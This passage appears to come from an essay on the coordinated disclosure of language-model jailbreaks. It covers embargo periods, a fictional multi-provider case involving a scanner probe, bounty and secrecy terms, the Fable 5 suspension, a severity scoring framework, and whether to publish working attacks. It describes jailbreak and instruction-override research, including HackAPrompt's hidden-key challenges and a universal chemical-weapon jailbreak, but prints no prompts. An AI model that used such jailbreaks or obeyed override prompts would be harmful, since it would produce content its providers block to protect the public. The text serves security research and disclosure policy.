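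Delaying disclosure further will not repair old copies of an open-weight model. Software practice offers two conflicting precedents. The AI security company HiddenLayer publishes details of flaws in unmaintained software after 45 days, according to its *Responsible disclosure policy*. Schneier favoured full disclosure, but thought it wrong to publish flaws in critical systems when they are hard to fix and exploiting them would cause serious harm. For open-weight models, the severity of the possible harm seems a better guide than the number of days elapsed.

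### What finders have published

Project Zero publishes unfixed flaws partly because its reports usually give an attacker only one part of an attack, and turning that part into a reliable attack takes considerable skill. A jailbreak prompt usually works as written, so publishing one before a fix is riskier than the record of software deadlines suggests. A finder can instead publish a limited advisory on the agreed date, which still puts some pressure on the provider. Schneier objects that vague announcements let suppliers deny the problem, but this objection is weaker if CERT/CC or another outside party has confirmed the attack.

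Some researchers have applied the 90-day disclosure period from software to a model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 that they could extract training data from ChatGPT, and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, 90 days later.

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested an automated attacker against three commercial models, and four of 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. He withheld the prompts and two of the five test objectives, but notified none of the providers, because earlier research had described this class of attack and he had found no new technical vulnerability.

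Withholding the prompts is easier to defend than notifying no one. Owiredu-Ashley kept them back because the exact wording might help attackers. If so, it might also have helped the providers, and he could have sent it to them with little effort, though they might not have learned much from four prompts of a well-known class. Withholding them also offers limited protection, because he lists the model that generated them among the things he released, and someone with enough computing power could use it to write new ones.

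### How two security firms set their periods

HiddenLayer sets a deadline of 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension if, for example, a patch is nearly ready. The 60 days start when HiddenLayer discovers the flaw or receives a written report of it, which may be before the supplier hears about it. If HiddenLayer found a flaw on 1 June and reported it on 20 June, the supplier would have 41 days, until 31 July. If a supplier does not acknowledge the report within 15 days, HiddenLayer treats the supplier as unresponsive and publishes after 45 days. When the flaw is in HiddenLayer's own products, outside finders must give it at least 90 days' notice.

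Mindgard's policy first gives a 90-day deadline, then sets publication at 30 days after Mindgard's initial report. Suppliers can get extensions of up to 30 days, which Mindgard may renew if they keep making progress. Two full extensions would bring the total to 90 days, but the policy doesn't give this explanation, so a supplier would have to ask for the actual date. The policy is clearer about retraining. Mindgard will consider retraining time when a provider asks for an extension, as long as the provider protects users with filters or other measures in the meantime.

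The two firms agree that a supplier should get weeks rather than years to fix a flaw, and that evidence of active attacks can justify a shorter deadline. Neither has a specific rule for a jailbreak that affects several providers who fix it at different speeds.

### A new probe for three hosted models and one open-weight model

Suppose a contributor to an open-source scanner discovers a new jailbreak and wants to add a probe for it. The jailbreak works on three hosted models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and on an open-weight model, Dogwood. She runs the prompt 100 times on each model with a mild forbidden request as the payload. She does not open a public issue or put her code in a public repository.

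On 1 March she reports the jailbreak to everyone who can fix it, and proposes to publish on 15 April, 45 days later.

| Recipient | What she sends on 1 March |
|---|---|
| The providers of Alder, Birch and Cedar | The exact prompt; the model name, settings and test times; the number of successes on that provider's model; the proposed date; a note that other providers have received the same prompt |
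| Dogwood's developer | The same, with the exact version of the model file and a request for advice to people who run the model |
| The scanner's maintainers | A private message that a probe is on its way and when she hopes to add it, without the prompt or a description of the technique |

Alder's provider adds a filter within two weeks. Birch's provider replies that it does not treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, but will retrain the model by mid-May and use a filter until then. Dogwood's developer publishes a filter that operators can install and promises a safer version. Cedar's provider does not answer three attempts to contact it, so on 16 March she asks CERT/CC for help, which it may decline to give.

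On 10 April she retests the three hosted models. The original prompt fails every time on Alder, but reworded versions succeed in 23 of 100 tries. On Birch, both the original and the reworded versions fail in all 100 tries, which suggests success rates below about 3 per cent for those prompts. Cedar has not changed. She sends the new results to each provider.

CERT/CC treats a supplier's silence as a reason to publish early and honest progress on a fix as a reason to wait. She has both reasons, because Cedar's provider has been silent while Birch's is making progress, and the same prompt works against both models. Publishing it to pressure Cedar's provider would also expose the users of Alder, Dogwood and possibly Birch.

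On 15 April she should publish an advisory without the prompt or the technique. It can name the four models, give the dates of her reports and the success rates, and link to Dogwood's filter. This warns Cedar's users and keeps her promise to publish something on that date. She can then extend the embargo on the prompt to 30 May, 90 days after her first report, to give Birch's provider time to retrain and Alder's time to improve its filter.

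The maintainers should not merge the probe (add it to the public code) before the embargo on the prompt ends, because merging it would publish the attack. They can review it privately in the last week. They can merge it sooner if all three hosted models pass a retest with new variants before 30 May and Dogwood's operators have had time to install the filter. They can also do so if someone else publishes the prompt, because secrecy would then protect very little. The drawback of waiting is that a business that uses one of these models cannot test its own application for the jailbreak until the merge.

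On 30 May the maintainers can merge the probe even if Cedar's provider still hasn't replied, as long as the jailbreak mainly produces things like insults or spam. If it also gets Dogwood to give substantial help with something like a weapon, they should leave the prompt out, because every old copy of Dogwood will remain vulnerable and other projects may copy the prompt before anyone can remove it. They could instead merge code that runs a user-supplied prompt, and the contributor could share hers privately with testers she trusts.

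Several problems would remain after the merge. Cedar may still be vulnerable, and nobody knows how many people run old versions of Dogwood that lack the filter. Reworded prompts may still work on Alder. Birch's next update could undo its retraining, so the maintainers would need to rerun the probe after each update, including unannounced ones.

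## Where a finder can report a jailbreak

To report a jailbreak to a real company, a contributor first has to find out whether anyone there accepts such reports and what she must agree to before sending one. The contributor who found a jailbreak in the fictional Alder, Birch and Cedar already knew whom to write to.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a finder's options for reporting a jailbreak are poor. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a non-profit for AI safety research, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for their developers. They write that many providers have no official channel for jailbreaks, that most existing programmes require finders to stay silent indefinitely, and that providers grade reports about their own models, often by rules outsiders cannot see.

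### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI (2026) asks for jailbreaks that defeat its biosafety challenge, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) asks for ones that reveal highly specific information about biological threats. A jailbreak that helped only with chemical weapons would not meet either company's terms, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the two bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

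OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first entrant to find one prompt that made the model answer all five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled the reward and made the bounty an ongoing programme, with GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope from the end of that month. OpenAI tells participants about later changes in scope, so an outsider may not know whether the programme covers the newest model.

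Anthropic gives accepted participants its list of harmful questions and free access to a version of its most advanced model with the current filters in place. It pays more when the model's answers are more detailed and accurate.

Anthropic has a separate programme for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report its terms, call it much more transparent than usual, and want similar programmes for other kinds of harm.

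| Route | Who can use it | Payment | Secrecy | Telling other affected providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants with a ChatGPT account | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak; sometimes less for partial success | Non-disclosure agreement | No exception stated |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix | Only with Anthropic's consent |
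| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No agreement; the finder coordinates the publication date with Anthropic | Allowed |
| E-mail to Anthropic | Anyone | None offered | Unclear for jailbreaks | Unclear for jailbreaks |
| E-mail to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Anyone | None offered | None stated | Not stated |
| Feedback buttons in Google's products | Any user | None offered | None stated | Not stated |

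In the May 2026 rules of its public security bounty, Anthropic puts jailbreaks out of scope but asks people to report them by e-mail, with enough detail to replicate the problem. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, contains the same request but lists a different address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a finder outside the bounties has nowhere to safely disclose a jailbreak for weapons of mass destruction directly to developers, which is too strong in Anthropic's case.

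The complaint is still partly valid, because a finder who has only an e-mail address doesn't know what will happen after they send a report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but both policies exclude jailbreaks from the vulnerabilities they cover, so the promise may not apply to jailbreak reports.

OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, which it introduced in March (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts prompt injections that hijack one of the company's agents and make it leak a user's data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. An attack that works 2 per cent of the time would not qualify, though it might be useful to someone who can send a victim hundreds of e-mails. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may still reward another kind of flaw if it leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy.

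These rules do not fully cover the contributor, who tested her jailbreak with a mild forbidden request. To claim either large reward, she would have to join the programme and then try the prompt on questions about biological weapons. If the jailbreak produced only insults or spam, she could not claim a bounty, but she could still e-mail Anthropic.

Payment is also uneven. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid channel. Its cyber programme nevertheless pays nothing. Some finders may forgo payment so that they can publish their work, but an unpaid programme depends on people who can afford to work for free.

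### What a secrecy agreement rules out

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose any jailbreak, the test questions, details of the classifiers or information about the models they tested. Anthropic may publish anything they submit. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 round covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications.

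A finder who submits a prompt through one of these bounties therefore cannot add it to an open-source scanner later without the provider's agreement, even if the provider fixed the problem years ago. The reform Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would not change this. It would let finders describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable period, but would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret.

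They also want exceptions so that finders can tell governments and other affected providers, because a finder who may tell only one company leaves the other providers exposed. Under its general policy, Anthropic asks finders to report separately to every affected organisation and promises never to restrict such reports. But that policy excludes adversarial testing of models, and the bounty rules forbid disclosure outside the programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous.

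Before she signs, a finder can avoid some of this trouble by asking for written permission to notify other providers. If the provider refuses, she could notify the others first and apply afterwards. She might then lose the reward, since Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks and she would have to explain who already knew about hers.

Anthropic says the agreement is meant to protect the programme's confidentiality. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy prevents a serious harm, because criminals could use a jailbreak published before it was fixed. They object that the agreements continue after that danger has passed and mainly protect the providers' reputations.

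The objection is more convincing for some information than for the rest. As the previous section explained, reworded versions of a jailbreak may still work after a provider blocks the original, so there can be a good reason to keep the prompt secret for longer. The test questions are sensitive too, because a reader can learn from them which facts about biological weapons matter. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from learning that a jailbreak existed, how severe it was and how many weeks the fix took.

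OpenAI has more freedom to publish when it is the finder. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually waits for a software supplier's consent before publishing a flaw, but may publish without consent if the supplier has not acted with appropriate diligence. The published terms of its biology bounty mention no such right for participants who think OpenAI is too slow.

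Barton-Cooper and Gleave fear that skilled people will avoid the bounties or post their jailbreaks on X instead. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. They also point to Hacker News comments criticising OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. A few comments cannot show how many people declined to take part, and only the providers know how many applied.

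### Why other providers leave jailbreaks out

SecurityWeek reported in October 2025 that Google had launched a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities that excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. Google said a reward programme was the wrong format for problems with content, but encouraged people to report them anyway. Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data from a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had.

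Providers have several reasons for this, one of which is that jailbreaks are hard to fix individually. On its Bugcrowd bounty page in 2024, OpenAI wrote that model safety issues need substantial research, unlike separate bugs that can be fixed directly, and it directed finders to a different form. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as saying, similarly, that the fixes require long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

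Google also has trouble reproducing reports. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that when a reported attack fails, Google's staff cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries. This real difficulty is a better reason to require a measured success rate than to refuse all jailbreak reports, and OpenAI already requires one for prompt injection.

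Some reports do not qualify for a reward. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful uses of a model that were already possible with other tools, including answers already available online. OpenAI similarly excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily found information. Paying for every such case would mean rewarding a large number of trivial reports.

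None of these reasons justifies leaving a finder with no private place to send a dangerous jailbreak. A company that declines to pay for a report can still read it, confirm that it arrived, and pass it to the right team.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternatives. A user can give a reply a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. The user can also fill in a separate form for legal complaints, which requests an explanation of why the content is unlawful in their country, but Google does not guarantee any action. Both routes are for complaints about a particular reply and have no place to explain the method that produced it.

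SpaceXAI has an e-mail address for reporting jailbreaks. In its file of security contacts, xAI told finders to e-mail its safety team about jailbreaks and prompt injection, and to report security flaws through its bounty programme. Barton-Cooper used the address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that it could produce step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI's *Trust & Safety* promises to take every report seriously, and someone may have read his. But a finder who hears nothing cannot tell whether to wait, write again or ask CERT/CC for help.

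Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and later withdrew its support. This shows that at least one developer worries about liability, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. An understaffed safety team would produce the same silence.

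### Safe harbour

A finder may also worry about getting into trouble just for testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action or suspend accounts over good-faith research.

Anthropic offers part of this in its public security bounty. It will not take legal action over research that follows the policy, but it alone decides whether the research was in good faith, and the promise does not mention account suspensions. The policy excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether it protects people who test for them. Accepted participants in the biology bounty have the clearest permission. Anthropic authorises them to attack a particular version of its model, but only if they sign the secrecy agreement.

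Anthropic's research guidelines require finders to avoid disrupting its systems, such as by using tools that generate substantial traffic. A full run of NVIDIA's NeMo Auditor, at about 79,000 requests, might well count as disruptive. Anthropic may also close false or theoretical reports from automated scanners, and it requires finders to validate each vulnerability and supply a working demonstration. A finder should therefore use few probes, agree on the volume of requests if she can, and confirm the hits by hand.

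Longpre and Appel propose a broader promise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which summarises a paper by 34 authors from fields including machine learning, security and law. Providers would publish rules for testing and commit not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher had broken them. This would give researchers more certainty than a promise that depends on the provider's judgement alone. Longpre and Appel also warn that a provider could read a ban on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" broadly enough to forbid ordinary safety research. Running a scanner could fall under either ban.

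Safe harbour requires providers to distinguish researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers. Clear rules make this easier. For example, a provider could require testers to register an account, stay under a request limit, and stop once they have shown that the attack works.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how a single jailbreak report led to the withdrawal of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

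Researchers at Amazon found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The Commerce Department issued the order, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

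People disagree about whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify this. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Moussouris, who saw a copy of Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive security work and did not involve mass exploitation. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

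These tests suggest that the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not already get. They come from Anthropic, whose product was off the market, but anyone with access to the other models and Amazon's prompts could repeat them. The tests do not show that the safeguards worked as intended. Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless to leave a margin for error, and it acknowledges that Amazon's technique got through part of this margin.

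The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The fix was the improved classifier, which Anthropic had trained in less than three weeks. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. A provider that treated every minor report this way could make its model much less useful.

### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. It drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published it as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one before.

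The assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** on how many kinds of target or attack does the same technique work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

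If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may raise this level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that led a current model to find it would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects it. By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would probably score zero or close to it, if Anthropic's tests are right. The framework might therefore have given the government a reason not to act, which matters because its main author is the company that lost sales.

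A technique that is already public gets the full discoverability score, while one that a trusted finder keeps confidential may get zero. This makes sense as an estimate of immediate danger, since fewer people can use a secret attack. But it may also push a responsible finder's report down the queue, and publishing the prompt would move it up. Providers could avoid this by ignoring discoverability when they set deadlines for fixes.

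Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the framework but want someone other than the provider to have a say in the grade. They argue that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand attacks, so they have a motive to score successful attacks too low. The rule against lowering a provisional level does not solve this, because the provider still chooses the four scores that determine that level. They propose a public rubric detailed enough for an independent expert to apply, appeals to such an expert, and published figures on how often a company's leaders overrule one. Their evidence of low grading is the companies' motive and their own experience. Published figures would help to show how common it is.

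The framework also covers only cyberattacks. A finder who jailbreaks a model into explaining how to make a biological weapon still depends on Anthropic's internal rubric or OpenAI's private challenge.

### One report for every affected provider

A finder who reports the same jailbreak to five companies currently has to follow five sets of rules. Longpre and Appel propose a single standard report with roughly the details any provider needs to reproduce a failure. It would also list the policies the flaw violates and include tags to help recipients decide what to fix first.

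The report would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would forward it to everyone who can help with a fix. Besides the model's developer, that might include its training data suppliers, the sites that host it, the companies that build applications on it and government agencies. The public would hear after a delay, which the centre could extend for sensitive flaws. This would greatly help the contributor with an attack on an open-weight model like Dogwood, since she cannot know who runs copies of it. But every extra recipient could leak the prompt, so perhaps many of them should get only a warning and a filter.

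Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearing house with additional powers. It would grade reports, pay rewards from a fund that the providers finance, and publish how long each company takes to fix its models. It would also check the identity of everyone who submits a report, whereas Longpre and Appel want providers to accept anonymous reports. There is good reason both for finders who fear a lawsuit to hide their names and for an organisation that handles instructions for weapons to ask for them. The clearing house could accept anonymous reports but require an identity check before it shares sensitive details or pays rewards.

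In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, which sends reports to CERT/CC. It gives a finder one place to start when a jailbreak affects several providers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as early-stage and dependent on providers choosing to respond.

Developers can also warn one another. Anthropic called for this in an earlier statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If a finder reports a jailbreak to one of these companies, the others may learn of it through the agreement. The finder can't rely on this, however, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it.

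The AI Vulnerability Database, one of the efforts that Longpre and Appel's report format builds on, is a public record of failures in AI systems. garak can turn scan results into reports for it. Submitting an unfixed jailbreak there could end an embargo, just as a public request to add a probe could. A finder should send the private reports first and use the database once she and the providers have agreed on what to publish. She should also check the generated report for attack prompts and harmful replies before submitting it.

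## Arguments for and against publishing working attacks

After a finder has reported a jailbreak and the agreed waiting period has ended, she and the scanner's maintainers still have to decide whether to publish the prompt itself. People who publish working attacks mostly take their arguments from software security, where the same dispute has lasted decades and produced some data.

### The case for publication in four premises

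Derczynski and colleagues included a short section on ethics when they released garak. They concede that the release may at first help malicious users attack language models. They expect the ecosystem to become safer overall when people report the weaknesses they find, and add that published exploits have motivated research into defences for ordinary software.

Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) defended a much larger release in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*. They ran a competition with $37,500 in prizes, in which more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries tried to override the instructions of three language models. Each of the ten challenges required making a model print an agreed phrase or reveal a hidden key. Contestants solved nine of them within a few days. The organisers then published over 600,000 prompts, about 78,000 of which had worked.

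Before the competition began, the organisers told their sponsors, including OpenAI, that they planned to release the data, but they did not give companies a period of private access to it. They thought this was acceptable because many jailbreaks were already online and the dataset contained no harmful content. They also hoped the release would encourage work on safety and make companies more careful about where they used language models.

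These two statements suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Similar attacks are already public, so one more adds little.
2. Defenders gain more from a published attack than attackers do.
3. Publication makes providers fix flaws sooner.
4. If attacks stay secret, smaller companies that use language models cannot test their own systems.

If all four premises are true, maintainers should usually publish. The premise about faster fixes goes further than either paper, since Derczynski and colleagues mention research into defences and Schulhoff and colleagues mention work on safety in general. But that premise is common in software security, and the case for publishing an unfixed attack is much weaker without it.

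### Are similar attacks already public?

The premise that similar attacks are already public is a claim about marginal risk, the harm a publication adds beyond what existing material makes possible. If six shops already sell copies of a bakery's key, a seventh makes a burglary only slightly more likely.

Schulhoff and colleagues write that their dataset introduces no significant new vulnerabilities. That claim seems a little too strong, because their contestants discovered a technique the organisers believed was new. The paper also sorts the attacks into 29 techniques, which saves an attacker the work of collecting and comparing them.

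The harmlessness of the agreed phrase is also only partly reassuring. Schulhoff and colleagues explain that an attacker could replace this payload with a request for hateful text or a patient's records, and the dataset contains thousands of wrappers that worked with the original phrase.

They could reply that the prompts soon stop working. They found at least 6,000 that work only some of the time, and they warn that prompts may fail when a provider updates a model. However, a prompt that no longer works is less useful to a tester. The reply therefore supports publishing old attacks for research, but it doesn't support publishing a new one on the grounds that it still works.

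The premise can also justify publishing too many attacks when many people rely on it. Suppose ten people each find an equally good jailbreak, and none is public. The first person to publish adds a lot of risk, but the other nine can then truthfully say that a similar attack is already available. If they all publish and the provider later fixes the first jailbreak, attackers will have nine others that may still work.

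### How well published jailbreaks work

A good jailbreak still adds something new if the ones already public produce useless answers. *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, using 313 questions that the models would normally refuse. Another language model scored the replies, giving each refusal 0 and any other reply the average of two ratings between 0 and 1, for how specific and how convincing it was.

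Many papers had claimed success rates near 100 per cent, but about two thirds of the jailbreaks averaged less than 0.2 on GPT-4o. One reason is that earlier researchers often counted any reply that did not refuse as a success, even if it was nonsense. When Souly and colleagues compared automated scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies, searching for refusal phrases overstated the jailbreaks' effectiveness by an average of 0.48 on the same scale. A scanner that only looks for refusals will have the same problem, so a hit does not show that the model gave an attacker anything useful.

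Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. They first applied the jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so that only the quality of its answers could vary. They then gave GPT-4o harmless multiple-choice questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

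These results make it less risky to publish a typical jailbreak, because it probably doesn't work very well. But they also weaken the argument that similar attacks are already public. If most public jailbreaks are poor, a new one that gets detailed and accurate answers could add a great deal to what attackers already have.

An attacker can try more than one jailbreak, however. When Souly and colleagues took the best result for each question, the average score was between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model. These scores somewhat overstate what an attacker would achieve, because he would have to recognise the best of 37 answers himself, and because some of the highest scores are the judge's mistakes. The results still show that a collection can be more dangerous than any single prompt in it, especially if a scanner can run the whole collection automatically.

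All three models are now old, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave more recently reported that combinations of simple public techniques still produce universal jailbreaks on some frontier models. A comparable new jailbreak would add little risk for those models, but it could add a lot for a model that resists the public techniques. Before publishing, a finder can check this by running a scanner's existing probes, alone and in combination, on each model the jailbreak affects.

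### SATAN and Metasploit

Long before jailbreaks existed, security specialists argued about whether publishing working attacks helps defenders more than attackers. In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that looked for security holes in other people's computers. Fisher explains in *A Look at SATAN* that the program scanned part of the Internet, probed each system that responded, and reported the weaknesses to the user.

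Mike Higgins, who chaired the steering committee of an international group of security response teams, compared releasing SATAN to giving a gun to a 12-year-old, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer World Expects Devil of a Time With Satan Program* (1995). He and others asked Farmer to give the program only to a small number of people who would use it responsibly. Farmer refused. He admitted that attackers would use SATAN to damage many systems, but said this would make administrators repair holes they had long ignored.

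*Quotes about SATAN*, a page in the program's documentation, includes a newspaper's equally alarming comparison of the release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses. It also includes a comment, made after the release, that SATAN left very obvious traces in the logs of any machine it scanned, which would have made it a poor choice for an attacker trying to avoid detection.

The disaster predicted for SATAN's release does not seem to have happened. Potter (1995), replying on the Bugtraq mailing list less than a week after the release, quoted an earlier joke that everyone had survived the attacks. In *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014), Farmer also said that the Internet had survived. But he was defending his own work, and the Internet could have survived a large increase in break-ins. SATAN's history is evidence against the most extreme warnings, but it doesn't show that the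 release made computers safer.

A restricted release of SATAN might not have worked, because an intruder had already stolen an early copy from Farmer's own system as he watched. His employer, Silicon Graphics, suggested that he give the program only to its customers, turn it into a company product, or not release it at all, but he left the company instead.

Many of the holes that SATAN looked for already had fixes, which administrators had failed to install. CERT/CC had also examined a test version and published a document about it, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), two days before the release. SATAN is therefore a better precedent for publishing a jailbreak that a provider has already fixed than one that nobody can yet stop.

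Metasploit is a closer precedent for a collection of jailbreaks, because it contains code that exploits vulnerabilities as well as code that finds them. Its critics have also complained that it gives attackers abilities they would otherwise lack. Many defenders use Metasploit, but this does not show whether it prevents more attacks than it is used to carry out. Studies that count attacks are more helpful, although they concern disclosure in general.

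### What studies of software disclosure found

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared attacks on flaws that finders had fully disclosed with attacks on flaws first reported privately. They used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack. According to a Temple University summary, the alerts came from 2006 and 2007, and the researchers matched them to a public vulnerability database.

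Under full disclosure, attacks started sooner, reached more of the firms and ended sooner, but the total number was about the same. In an article for the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra explain that attackers move on when an attack stops working, so the early end suggests that defenders also acted faster. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), their earlier analysis of 960 clients of a security company, found a slight fall in the total.

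This moderately supports the case for publication, but it does not show that defenders gain more. The same number of attacks can do more damage if they come before anyone is ready. The firms in the study were also paying for professional protection, and Ransbotham and Mitra warn that poorer or less sophisticated groups may suffer more from disclosure. Finders also chose which flaws to disclose fully, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways.

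Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. They suggest that attackers may choose times when security staff are busy. A scanner that adds dozens of unfixed jailbreaks in one release might cause similar trouble for providers.

Nandkumar, Arora and Telang (2006) found a more complicated pattern in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*. Secret flaws and flaws that were public but unpatched both attracted fewer attacks, on average, than patched flaws. Patching a secret flaw caused a sudden rise in attacks, followed by a gradual decline. One likely reason is that attackers learn about the flaw from the patch and attack people who haven't installed it. This is much less of a problem for hosted models.

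Probes usually contain working attacks, but none of these results separates working attacks from descriptions of flaws. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) addresses published attacks more directly. With the Cyentia Institute, the company examined 473 software flaws disclosed in 2019 and used by attackers. For about a third of them, exploit code was published before a patch existed, and in those cases attackers had an average head start of 47 days.

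This supports withholding a working prompt until there is a fix, but the evidence is limited. Kenna Security sells products that help companies decide which flaws to patch, so it benefits from concern about flaws. Its sample contains only flaws that attackers used, so it can't show how often published exploit code leads to an attack. The company also acknowledges that published code may make attacks easier to detect without making them more common.

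Derczynski and colleagues concede that attackers gain at first, and together the studies support this. The net benefit Derczynski and colleagues expect is plausible, but it depends on defenders acting on what they learn, and the data on software do not show that the benefit usually outweighs the early harm.

### Does publication speed up fixes?

Software suppliers have often delayed repairs until someone threatened to publish the flaw. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) uses data from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus and concludes that disclosure speeds up the release of patches.

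Their data are harder to interpret than this suggests. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analysed them and found that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. The post suggests that this is because finders report the most dangerous flaws privately and suppliers fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, its author concluded that patches took 35 per cent longer under private disclosure, and 63 per cent longer in a later version of the model.

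However, the author seems to have read the first result backwards. The statistical model estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a positive figure for private disclosure means patches appear sooner. Unless the labels for public and private disclosure are swapped in the data, the re-analysis does not support the claim that publicity speeds up fixes. It is not strong evidence against the claim either, because the model explains little of the variation in patch times. The published finding of Arora and colleagues therefore remains as moderate support for the premise.

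There is some evidence that model providers respond to published attacks. Souly and colleagues found that two versions of GCG, an optimised attack published in 2023, worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. They suggest that developers may have trained the newer models against GCG. We can't tell from this whether a private report would have had the same effect.

A private report may well be enough to get a jailbreak fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. They acknowledge that some people will publish early anyway to get attention, retaliate against a company or force a quick fix. Publication is most useful as pressure when a provider has ignored a private report, and even then the finder can start with an advisory that leaves out the prompt.

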